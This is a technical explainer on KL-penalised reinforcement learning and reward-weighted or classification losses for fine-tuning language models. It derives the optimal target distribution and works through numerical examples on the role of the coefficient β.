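# KL-penalised reinforcement learning and supervised classification losses in language-model fine-tuning

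## Background: rewards, KL penalties and classification losses

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In one common form, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. There are two broad ways to do this. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, often minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Supervised learning minimises a loss on the graded answers, either by imitating them with weights that depend on the grade or by treating the grade as a label for a classifier to predict. The formulas overlap a good deal, which raises the question of whether the two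 approaches are equivalent.

### Completions and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the same factorisation.

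A completion is the whole text a model produces in answer to a prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability of completion y given prompt x. If the first token of a two-token completion has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the completion has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Natural logarithms turn this product into a sum, −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 nats. A completion of 500 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −112 nats, which is a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. Nearly all calculations in this field therefore use log-probabilities, and the useful quantity is usually the difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same text.

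The base model, π0, is the fixed model that training starts from. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent normally takes a long series of actions in a changing environment. Fine-tuning is usually simpler. Lambert explains that the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole completion counts as a single action, and the policy receives one reward at the end.

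To produce a completion, software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The sampler is the version of the model that supplies these probabilities, which may be the current policy or a slightly older copy.

### Rewards

The reward r(x, y) is a number that grades a completion. Sometimes it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four completions of the same prompt and asked them to pick the best. They then trained the reward model so that a softmax over its four scores gave a high probability to the labeller's choice. Comparisons worked better than grades because people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers.

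For mathematics problems and programming tasks, an automatic checker can supply the reward. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on the code, and returns 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert thinks training on it unavoidably leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the text gets worse.

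### The policy gradient

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all completions, of π(y|x) times r(x, y). Training needs the gradient of this sum, meaning the direction in which to nudge the network's parameters. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the result is again an average over the policy's own completions:

∇ E[r] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Each training step samples some completions from the model, multiplies the gradient of each completion's log-probability by its reward, and updates the parameters in the direction of the average. This makes high-reward completions more likely.

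This estimate is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that the weight on each completion becomes r − b. The subtraction costs nothing on average. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's samples, and b times zero is still zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the completion it applies to. One choice that Lambert describes is the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt. Say a model writes four solutions and one passes the check. The passing solution gets weight 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. An update with these weights raises the log-probability of the success and lowers that of the failures, although no reward was negative. (GRPO, a popular variant, standardises each reward against its group.)

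All this assumes on-policy training, in which the completions come from the current policy. Training is off-policy when they come from an older copy or a different model. Training is often not strictly on-policy, because Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and the sampler is out of date after the first step. The usual correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the policy's probability to the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token probability 0.10 and the policy now gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also switches off the update for a token whose ratio has already moved far enough in the intended direction. In work on human preferences, "on-policy" is used more loosely and can mean any completions from the checkpoint that training began with.

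### KL divergence and the penalised objective

A log-ratio is the log of a completion's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the base model. The KL divergence between two distributions is their average log-ratio over samples from the first, so its value depends on which comes first.

Suppose that only two completions, A and B, are possible. The base model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and training has moved the policy to an even split. Then

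KL(policy, base) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(base, policy) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

The gap between the two orders is modest here. It becomes dramatic when one model nearly rules out what the other allows.

| Policy's probability of B | Base model's probability of B | KL(policy, base) | KL(base, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
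| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | infinite |

The penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(policy, base), often called the reverse KL. It is large when the policy often produces text that the base model would almost never write (second row), but small when the policy stops producing text that the base model writes occasionally (third row).

The KL-penalised objective, which training maximises, is

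E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π0)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of a nat in units of reward. Let B earn reward 1 and A earn 0. A policy that stays at the base model scores 0.1 whatever β is. At β = 0.1 the even split scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, a clear gain. At β = 1 it scores 0.5 − 0.51 = −0.01, and the policy would have done better not to move so far. (The exact optimum is the base model reweighted by exp(reward/β).) Because β converts nats into reward, its value means little without the scale of the reward: doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's completions, and then used β = 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another.

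No one can sum over all possible completions of a real prompt, so training estimates the KL from samples. The log-ratio of a sampled completion is an estimate of the divergence, and averaging over many gives a good one. A single log-ratio can be negative (−0.59 when the even-split policy above happens to write A), though the KL itself never is. Ziegler and colleagues simply fold the penalty into the reward:

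R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

and run the policy gradient on R. The log-ratio itself changes as the policy changes, which adds a term to the gradient, but the term is β times the average of ∇ log π and vanishes for the same reason that a baseline does. Other implementations add the KL to the loss as a separate term.

The log-ratio of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small shifts can add up to a large divergence in longer completions. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The standard penalty also gives every token's log-ratio equal weight. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting each one by the pretrained model's certainty at that token, which leaves the policy freer to explore where that certainty is low. This worked better than the standard penalty in the paper's experiments on addition problems.

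Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the base model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Their targets were 6 and 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens.

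### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs. The reward came from rules adapted from a textbook on melodic composition. These rules were admittedly incomplete, so the penalty was used to preserve what the network had learned from real music. A comparison network trained only on the rules ended up choosing notes to which the original network gave an average log-probability of −3.65, about what a random pick among the 38 available actions would get. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters, and gave several reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety in the output and keeps the policy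 near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the task definition, since labellers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings like "easily easily easily!". In another case, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the policy stayed close to natural language while learning to write sexually explicit continuations, which labellers had been told to rate very low.

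Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback still use the KL penalty as of 2026, while many trained to reason using automatic checkers no longer do.

### Cross-entropy, logistic loss and the log-ratio as a score

Supervised training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is minus the log of the probability the model gives it. If a model gives probability 0.25 to the token that comes next, the loss is 1.39; raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. Summed over the tokens of a completion, the loss is −log π(y|x), so training a model to imitate a completion means raising its log-probability. The policy gradient uses the same log-probability gradient, multiplied by a weight that may be negative.

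Logistic loss is cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. A classifier outputs a real-valued score s, and the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it into a probability of "yes". A score of 2 becomes 0.88. The loss is then −ln σ(2) = 0.13 if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − σ(2)) = 2.13 if the label is 0. The gradient with respect to the score is σ(s) minus the label, which is −0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a confident mistake produces a much larger correction than a confident correct prediction.

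Normally a classifier has an output layer of its own. Lambert describes outcome reward models of this sort, in which a language model with one extra linear layer learns from logistic loss to predict whether a solution is correct. A classification loss on log-ratios does away with the extra layer and takes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

s = β · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

When a log-ratio is used as a classifier's score, a completion counts as good if the policy gives it more probability than the base model does. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so every score is zero and the implied classifier gives every completion a 50% chance of being good. If the policy later gives a completion twice the base model's probability, the log-ratio is 0.69 and, at β = 1, the classifier gives it a 67% chance. The loss on a completion labelled good falls only if the policy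 becomes more likely to write it, relative to the base model. Training the classifier therefore also trains the policy, because they are the same network.

The coefficient β seems to act in the same direction here as before. The classifier assigns a probability of 90% when the score is 2.2. Reaching that score takes a log-ratio of 2.2 nats at β = 1 but 22 nats at β = 0.1, so a small β requires a much larger move away from the base model for the same confidence.

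The best-known loss of this family, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes two completions of one prompt, of which people preferred one, and applies the sigmoid to the difference between their scores. Taking the difference cancels a per-prompt constant that nobody can compute, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Conversely, a classifier's score can serve as a reward. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on product reviews and used its score for "positive", before the sigmoid, as the reward.

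The penalised objective and the classification loss thus both use a reward, a base model and a coefficient β, but this overlap leaves three questions open. The first is whether the two kinds of training have the same target distribution over completions. The second is whether they make the same updates during training, which matters because a real run stops long before any exact optimum. The third is how β affects drift, the change in the model's output or behaviour relative to the base model, both on the trained task and elsewhere.

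## The distribution that the KL penalty aims at

For a given reward, base model and β, the penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, which is the base model reweighted by exp(reward/β). This optimum does not depend on the policy being trained, so maximising penalised reward amounts to fitting a distribution that is fixed before training starts.

### Deriving the target

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

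J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

Both sums run over all completions with the same weights π(y), so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β, and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because it doesn't sum to one. Its sum is the normaliser,

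Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by Z gives the target distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The bracket therefore equals Z · π*(y). Since log Z is the same for every completion, it comes out of the sum, and what remains is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

An appendix to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) goes through the same steps. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum, with a score of β · log Z. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β · KL(π, π*). *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) also derives this gap.

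We can check this with the earlier two-completion example, in which the base model writes B 10% of the time and only B earns a reward of 1. At β = 1, Z = 0.9 + 0.1 · e = 1.172, so the target writes B with probability 0.272/1.172 = 0.23 and scores log Z = 0.159. The even split has a KL divergence of 0.169 nats from this target, so it scores 0.159 − 0.169 = −0.01, which matches the direct calculation.

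The penalty measures how far the policy is from the base model, while KL(π, π*) measures how far it is from the target, and only KL(π, π*) is zero at the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) adds that the identity also applies to models that cannot represent π* exactly. Within any restricted set of policies, the one with the highest penalised reward also has the smallest KL(π, π*).

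Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of a prompt, so it differs from prompt to prompt and can be estimated by sampling. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and the numerator by the same factor, which leaves the target unchanged. The target gives zero probability to any completion that has zero probability under the base model, whatever its reward. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this restriction as the first limit on what training with a fixed base model can achieve.

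### How β trades reward against familiarity

Z cancels when one compares two completions of the same prompt:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π0(y) / π0(y′) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

If two completions have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target distribution as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the base model solves a problem by algebra ten times as often as by geometry, and a checker gives both solutions the same reward. Algebra is then also ten times as likely as geometry under the target. Optimising the penalised reward exactly would therefore keep the rarer method, but it would not shift probability towards accepted solutions that are better in ways the reward doesn't measure.

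The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability ratio between two completions by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 gives a factor of 2.7, and a difference of 1 gives a factor of about 22,000. If the base model writes the better completion a thousand times less often than the worse one, the better one is more likely under the target once d/β exceeds log 1000, or about 6.9.

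The exponential makes small reward differences matter a great deal when β is small. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used on one task, a difference of 0.1 in their rescaled reward, a tenth of a standard deviation, changes the ratio of two summaries' probabilities in the target by a factor of 28. A reward model could easily misjudge the difference between two summaries by that much. So the target is reliable only if errors in reward differences are small relative to β, whether or not training ever reaches it.

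### Rewards of 0 and 1

With an automatic checker that returns 0 or 1, everything depends on a single number for each prompt, the base model's success rate p. The normaliser has two terms,

Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

and the target's success rate is p · exp(1/β) / Z. Dividing this by the failure rate, (1 − p)/Z, gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p) · exp(1/β). Taking logarithms,

log-odds of success under π* = log-odds under π0 + 1/β

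Dymetman works out the divergence as well. Because the target leaves the proportions among correct completions alone, and likewise among wrong ones, the KL from the base model depends only on the two success rates. Writing q for the target's success rate, it is q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For a prompt that the base model solves one time in five, the formulas give these values:

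| β | Log-odds of success | Success rate | Factor on each correct completion | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (base model) | −1.386 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.386 | 0.405 | 2.02 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 3.24 | 0.474 |
| 0.25 | 2.614 | 0.932 | 4.66 | 1.266 |
| 0.1 | 8.614 | 0.9998 | 5.00 | 1.607 |

The last column levels off because the correct completions start with a fifth of the probability, so their share can't grow more than fivefold. A correct completion has log-ratio 1/β − log Z, which is smaller than log(1/p) because Z is larger than p · exp(1/β). Wrong completions have negative log-ratios. The KL is the average of these log-ratios, so it cannot exceed log(1/p), which is 1.609 nats for p = 0.2.

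The same β gives different success rates on different prompts. At β = 0.25, the target succeeds 98% of the time on a prompt with p = 0.5, but only 36% of the time on a prompt with p = 0.01. The upper limit on the target's divergence is also higher for the harder prompt, at 4.6 nats compared with 0.7. Dymetman calculates that a 90% success rate requires β = 0.23 when p = 0.1 and β = 0.45 when p = 0.5. When p = 0.9 it requires an infinite β, because the base model already succeeds 90% of the time. Dymetman prefers to choose the success rate, estimate p from a batch of the base model's completions, and then solve for β.

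Rewards of −1 and 1 shift the log-odds by 2/β, twice as much as rewards of 0 and 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives β · log Z for any pair of reward values, with the sampler in place of the base model. It states that the success rate in the formula must be the rate for the particular prompt and sampler. An average over the whole dataset generally estimates something else.

Developers sometimes care whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts this probability in place of the ordinary reward and finds an optimum of the same form, but with an effective coefficient that varies by prompt:

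effective β = β / ( k · (1 − q)^(k−1) )

Here q is the optimal policy's success rate, so the equation defines it only implicitly. For k = 4 and β = 0.25, the solution is a success rate of 0.54 per attempt on the prompt with p = 0.2, compared with 0.93 in the table. On a prompt with p = 0.001, the success rate is 0.28, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary reward. The pass@k objective thus moves the policy less than the ordinary reward does on prompts where at least one of several attempts would probably succeed anyway, and more where success is rare.

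### The limit of small β

As β goes to zero, the factor on wrong completions goes to zero and the factor on correct ones goes to 1/p, so the target converges to the base model conditioned on success. Dymetman proves this convergence and calls the limit the filtered model. One can sample from it without training by drawing completions from the base model and discarding those that fail. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate such samples.

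When β is exactly zero, every policy that always succeeds scores 1, whether it varies its answers or repeats a single one, so the objective has no unique optimum. Each of these policies has a KL from the base model of log(1/p) plus its KL from the filtered model, so the filtered model is the closest to the base model. A policy that always writes the same correct completion, which the base model writes 0.2% of the time, has a KL of log 500 = 6.2 nats. The policy in training can therefore exceed the ceiling of 1.609 nats, which applies only to the target. As a rough diagnostic, when the measured KL on a prompt exceeds log(1/p), the policy has moved further from the base model than the exact optimum would at any positive β.

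The target distribution is harder to reach than to write down, because a language model has to generate text one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the rule for each step. The probability of each possible next token is proportional to the base model's probability for that token, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might continue the text after adding it.

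Suppose the first token commits the model to method A or method B. The base model picks A 80% of the time and then succeeds 10% of the time; it picks B 20% of the time and then succeeds 60% of the time, so its overall success rate is p = 0.2. At β = 0.25, the average of exp(reward/β) is 6.4 for A and 33.2 for B, so the target picks B with probability 0.57. As β approaches 0, this probability approaches 0.6, because B contributes 0.12 of the 0.2 success rate. To match the target, the model must account for each method's chance of success in its first-token probabilities, and it must do the same for the possible continuations at every later token.

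A model that can't do this may end up with a quite different distribution. Dymetman shows this in an example small enough to compute exactly, with three tokens, sequences of length three, and success whenever the last token equals the first. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% in total to the six correct sequences that use two different tokens.

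When we compare two policies by KL(π, π*), we divide the difference in their success rates by β but not the difference in their distances from the base model. If β is small enough, even a slight gain in success therefore outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and a transformer doesn't have the toy policy's limitation because it can look back at every earlier token. But the toy policy also collapsed at small β when Dymetman let it look back at both earlier tokens, which allowed it to represent the filtered model exactly. Starting training from the solution for a moderate β instead of from the base model greatly reduced the collapse. So the collapse depends partly on the path that training takes, and it would be unwise to infer a real model's loss of variety from the formula for π*.

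### Repeated steps against the latest policy

So far the penalty has always referred to the base model. Some methods apply it to the latest policy instead, or replace the base model with the current policy every so often. Let η be the KL coefficient in each such step, and suppose that each step reaches its exact optimum. Then

π1 ∝ π0 · exp(r/η)

π2 ∝ π1 · exp(r/η) = π0 · exp(2r/η)

and after K steps

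πK ∝ π0 · exp(K · r/η)

This is the target of a single step with β = η/K against the base model. The rows for β = 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 in the table above are therefore also the policies after 1, 2, 4 and 10 exact steps with η = 1. A penalty against the latest policy limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far it eventually drifts. With 0/1 rewards, the sequence approaches the filtered model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the expected reward after K exact steps is within η · log(1/p)/K of the maximum, averaged over prompts. This bound is loose. After four steps in the example, it allows a shortfall of 0.40, while the true shortfall is 0.07.

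Actual training departs from this calculation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence for runs that periodically reset the base model, and tests it. Resets behaved like a lower β on the learned reward, but did significantly better on the true reward, which the learned one only approximates. The formula cannot account for this difference, and the paper looks to optimisation dynamics for an explanation.

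One can also penalise distance from both models at once. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does this for conversations, with an update that mixes the base model and the latest policy before applying the reward. With a fixed reward, and a share a of the penalty on the base model, the update is

πk+1 ∝ π0^a · πk^(1−a) · exp(a · r/β)

The effect of the reward now levels off instead of accumulating. With a = 0.1, the coefficient on the reward reaches 65% of 1/β after ten steps, and the policy converges to the ordinary target π* for that β.

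A similar result holds for a run that stops early. Tan and Hong analyse idealised training by natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in the output distribution rather than in the parameters. Such a run starts from the base model and passes through the target distributions for smaller and smaller values of β until it reaches the target for the β it was set, so stopping early is like finishing a run with a larger β. Standard optimisers follow a different path, and it is unclear how closely they track this one.

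### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood of some evidence, and π* as the posterior.

Their appendix defines the evidence as the text meeting a given standard. It assumes that the reward is never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted as the probability that a given text meets the standard. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* at β = 1 is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The penalised objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, and raising such a bound is known as variational inference, a standard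 method of approximate Bayesian inference.

The reading also gives β a concrete meaning for 0/1 rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the target unchanged and makes the rewards 0 for success and −1 for failure. The target is then the base model's output filtered by a checker that accepts every correct solution and accepts a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). At β = 0.25 the checker accepts 1.8% of wrong solutions, which raises a base success rate of 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.018) = 0.93. Repeated steps against the latest policy fit this reading less well, because they amount to updating on the same evidence each time as if it were new.

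Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning (RL) is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not fix this, because a language model should write a range of texts, not only the best one. The KL penalty prevents this collapse by turning the problem into one of matching a distribution.

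They support this with what they call a double dissociation. RL without the divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimising a divergence without RL works well. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which gets comparable results by minimising KL(π*, π). This is the opposite order from the penalised objective, and the method is not equivalent to RL. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it fits the target, not because it maximises reward. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) adds that the penalised reward changes as the policy changes, unlike the reward in a standard RL problem.

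This view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. If a model fine-tuned against swearing still swears, either the target gives some probability to swearing or training didn't approximate the target well enough, and the two problems need different fixes. The same target can also be used without any training, for example by discarding bad samples as the model generates them.

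The conclusion about RL is more doubtful than the identity behind it, which is a theorem. The penalised objective equals the divergence from π* multiplied by −β, plus a constant, so mathematics alone can't show that one description is right and the other wrong. The argument has to rest on the dissociation, and one half of that has weakened since 2022. Lambert reports that many developers who train on automatic checkers have dropped the KL penalty, which would make little sense if dropping it always ruined the text.

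Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view had yet to explain a result from Bai and colleagues, who found that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL throughout training. Target distributions close to the base model do follow this pattern. Their expected reward exceeds the base model's by about √(2 · V · KL), where V is the variance of the reward under the base model. It is unclear whether this explains the pattern over a whole training run.

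### Objections to the Bayesian reading

For many tasks, such as translation or fixing a bug, varied outputs are not useful. The user wants the best output the model can find, and a policy that always gives it is not degenerate in any way that matters. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, but they reply that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

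If the aim is variety, the reward can include it directly. For example, one could ask the model for ten different attempts and score each by what it adds to the previous ones. The pass@k objective above is a simple version of this idea. The base model's distribution mostly reflects text from the internet, so there is no obvious reason why staying close to it would produce the right kind of variety. On this view, the KL penalty is only a practical aid to exploration and to the reward model's accuracy, and there is less reason to use it as the reward improves.

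Which side is right depends partly on what the model is for. If people want a system that predicts or summarises what humans know, staying close to human text is valuable in itself, and it offers some protection where good feedback may never be available. Conditioning the base model on feedback is then a sensible description of the goal. If they want a system that makes decisions, training on text is only a means to that end.

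The derivation assumed that the policy writes the entire completion. When a model queries a search engine or talks with a user, part of the text comes from outside, and the formula π0 · exp(r/β)/Z for whole texts no longer gives the optimal policy. Suppose a model can choose a safe action with reward 0.8 or a risky one that earns 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss by the environment. The base model chooses each with equal probability, and β = 0.1. Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) multiplies the safe option by exp(8), about 3,000, and the risky one by the average of exp(10) and exp(0), about 11,000. The reweighted distribution favours the risky action only because it also raises the probability of reward 1 after that action to nearly 1, and the model cannot control the coin. Under the policy that maximises the penalised reward, the risky action counts at its average reward of 0.5, so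 the safe action is more likely by a factor of exp(3), about 20. A token-by-token rule still gives this optimum, provided that it takes plain averages of the value wherever the environment moves.

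## Supervised training with reward weights

One can fit a policy π to the target distribution π* without a policy gradient by sampling completions from the base model, giving each a weight that grows with its reward, and training π to imitate them in proportion to their weights. With exponential weights, this amounts to maximum likelihood on samples from π*. KL-penalised reinforcement learning has the same target but minimises KL(π ‖ π*), whereas this method minimises KL(π* ‖ π), so the results can differ when the policy cannot match π* exactly.

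### Two ways of fitting one target

The KL divergence from the target to the policy is

KL(π*, π) = Σ π*(y) · log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) · log π(y)

Only the second sum depends on the policy. Maximising it, which is what maximum likelihood on samples from π* would do, therefore minimises KL(π*, π). Nobody can sample from π* directly, but substituting π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z turns the sum into an average over the base model's completions:

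Σ π*(y) · log π(y) = E[ exp(r(y)/β)/Z · log π(y) ], with y drawn from π0

Reward-weighted likelihood uses weights that are always positive. The distribution it averages over stays fixed, so a developer can collect and score every completion before training starts.

KL-penalised RL minimises KL(π, π*) rather than KL(π*, π). Both divergences are zero only at π = π*, so a model that can represent the target and trains all the way to the optimum reaches π* with either one. Otherwise, the order of the arguments matters, because KL(π*, π) is large if the policy misses common parts of the target, while KL(π, π*) is large if the policy often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target.

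Suppose a program names a variable either "count" or "total", refers to it again later, and runs only if the two names match. The base model picks each name independently and with equal probability, so half its programs run. With a reward of 1 for a program that runs, 0 otherwise, and β = 0.25, the target has two peaks, with 49% of the probability on each matching pair.

Now let the policy have adjustable probabilities for each name but no way to look back at the first name when it writes the second. Such a policy can have only one peak. To make "count, count" more likely than either mismatched pair, it must choose "count" more than half the time in both places, and then "total, total" becomes the least likely pair of all. The best fits under the two divergences are:

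| | count, count | total, total | Mismatched | Programs that run | KL(π*, π) | KL(π, π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| KL-penalised RL | 0.958 | under 0.001 | 0.042 | 96% | 3.09 | 0.67 |

Under the target, each name appears half the time in each position. Weighted likelihood training matches those frequencies and leaves the policy unchanged. RL concentrates the policy on one of the two pairs, which could be either, and gives the other almost no probability.

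A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it would not fail in this way. Limited capacity or a short training run might still produce milder versions of the same difference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* similarly warns that fitting π* by squared log-ratios can lead to yet another solution in a restricted model class.

### Where the method came from

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) traces reward-weighted likelihood to a 1997 paper by Dayan and Hinton and to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007. In reward-weighted regression, the current policy acts and collects rewards. A supervised step then fits a new policy to those actions, weighting each by exp(return/β), where the return is the total reward that follows the action. The new policy collects the next batch, and the process repeats.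 The method is derived from expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two partial optimisations. AIhub's *reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) describes the same alternation as improving a single lower bound, first with respect to the data and then with respect to the policy, where the policy step is ordinary supervised learning.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) adapted the loop to simulated robots and animals in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They start with a limit on KL(π, μ), where μ is the policy that collected the data, and derive a target policy π* proportional to μ · exp(advantage/β). They then fit π to this target by minimising KL(π*, π). The exponential weights therefore come from the reverse-KL constraint, and the likelihood loss is a separate choice about how to approximate π*.

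The advantage is the return minus a baseline, which is the average return from the same situation. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in their experiments, although in theory it should make no difference here, because shifting all of a prompt's rewards equally leaves that prompt's target unchanged.

A likely reason is that their loss, like most practical versions, omits the division by Z. For example, if rewards are 0 or 1, β = 0.1, and the base model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, the average weights on their completions without the division are about 11,014 and 221. The easier prompt therefore counts about fifty times as much. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward changes these averages to about 74 and 200. The difference in weights would not affect a policy that could match every prompt's target exactly, but it matters for a real network, which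 shares parameters across prompts and trains for a limited number of steps.

### The target behind each weighting

Any non-negative weight w on samples from π0 defines a target, namely π0 · w divided by the average weight. Choosing the weight therefore means choosing the distribution to imitate. Consider four completions that are equally likely under the base model and have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

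| Weight | Target before normalising | Probabilities under the target | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | π0 · exp(r) | 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.75 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.1 | π0 · exp(10r) | 0.86, 0.12, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.97 |
| r | π0 · r | 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 1 if r is above 0.7, otherwise 0 | π0 restricted to r above 0.7 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.90 |

Only the exponential weights give a target equal to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for the reward as given. Adding 1 to every reward in the example leaves the exponential targets unchanged but flattens the linear target to 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. Doubling every reward sharpens the exponential targets but has no effect on the linear target.

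Linear weighting still solves a KL-penalised problem, but with log r as the reward and β = 1. A fall in r from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore lowers the reward as much as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Because log r is undefined when r is negative, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which writes the loss as a cross-entropy against the sampler's distribution times r, gives completions with negative r zero weight. Qin and Springenberg approximate linear weighting by duplicating completions, so one that clears three quality thresholds appears in their dataset three times.

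When an automatic checker returns 0 or 1, the linear weight and the 0/1 weight are the same. The loss is then the average of −log π(y) over the completions that passed. This is rejection fine-tuning, and its target is the base model conditioned on success. Exponential weights at a positive β would also keep the failures, but with a lower weight.

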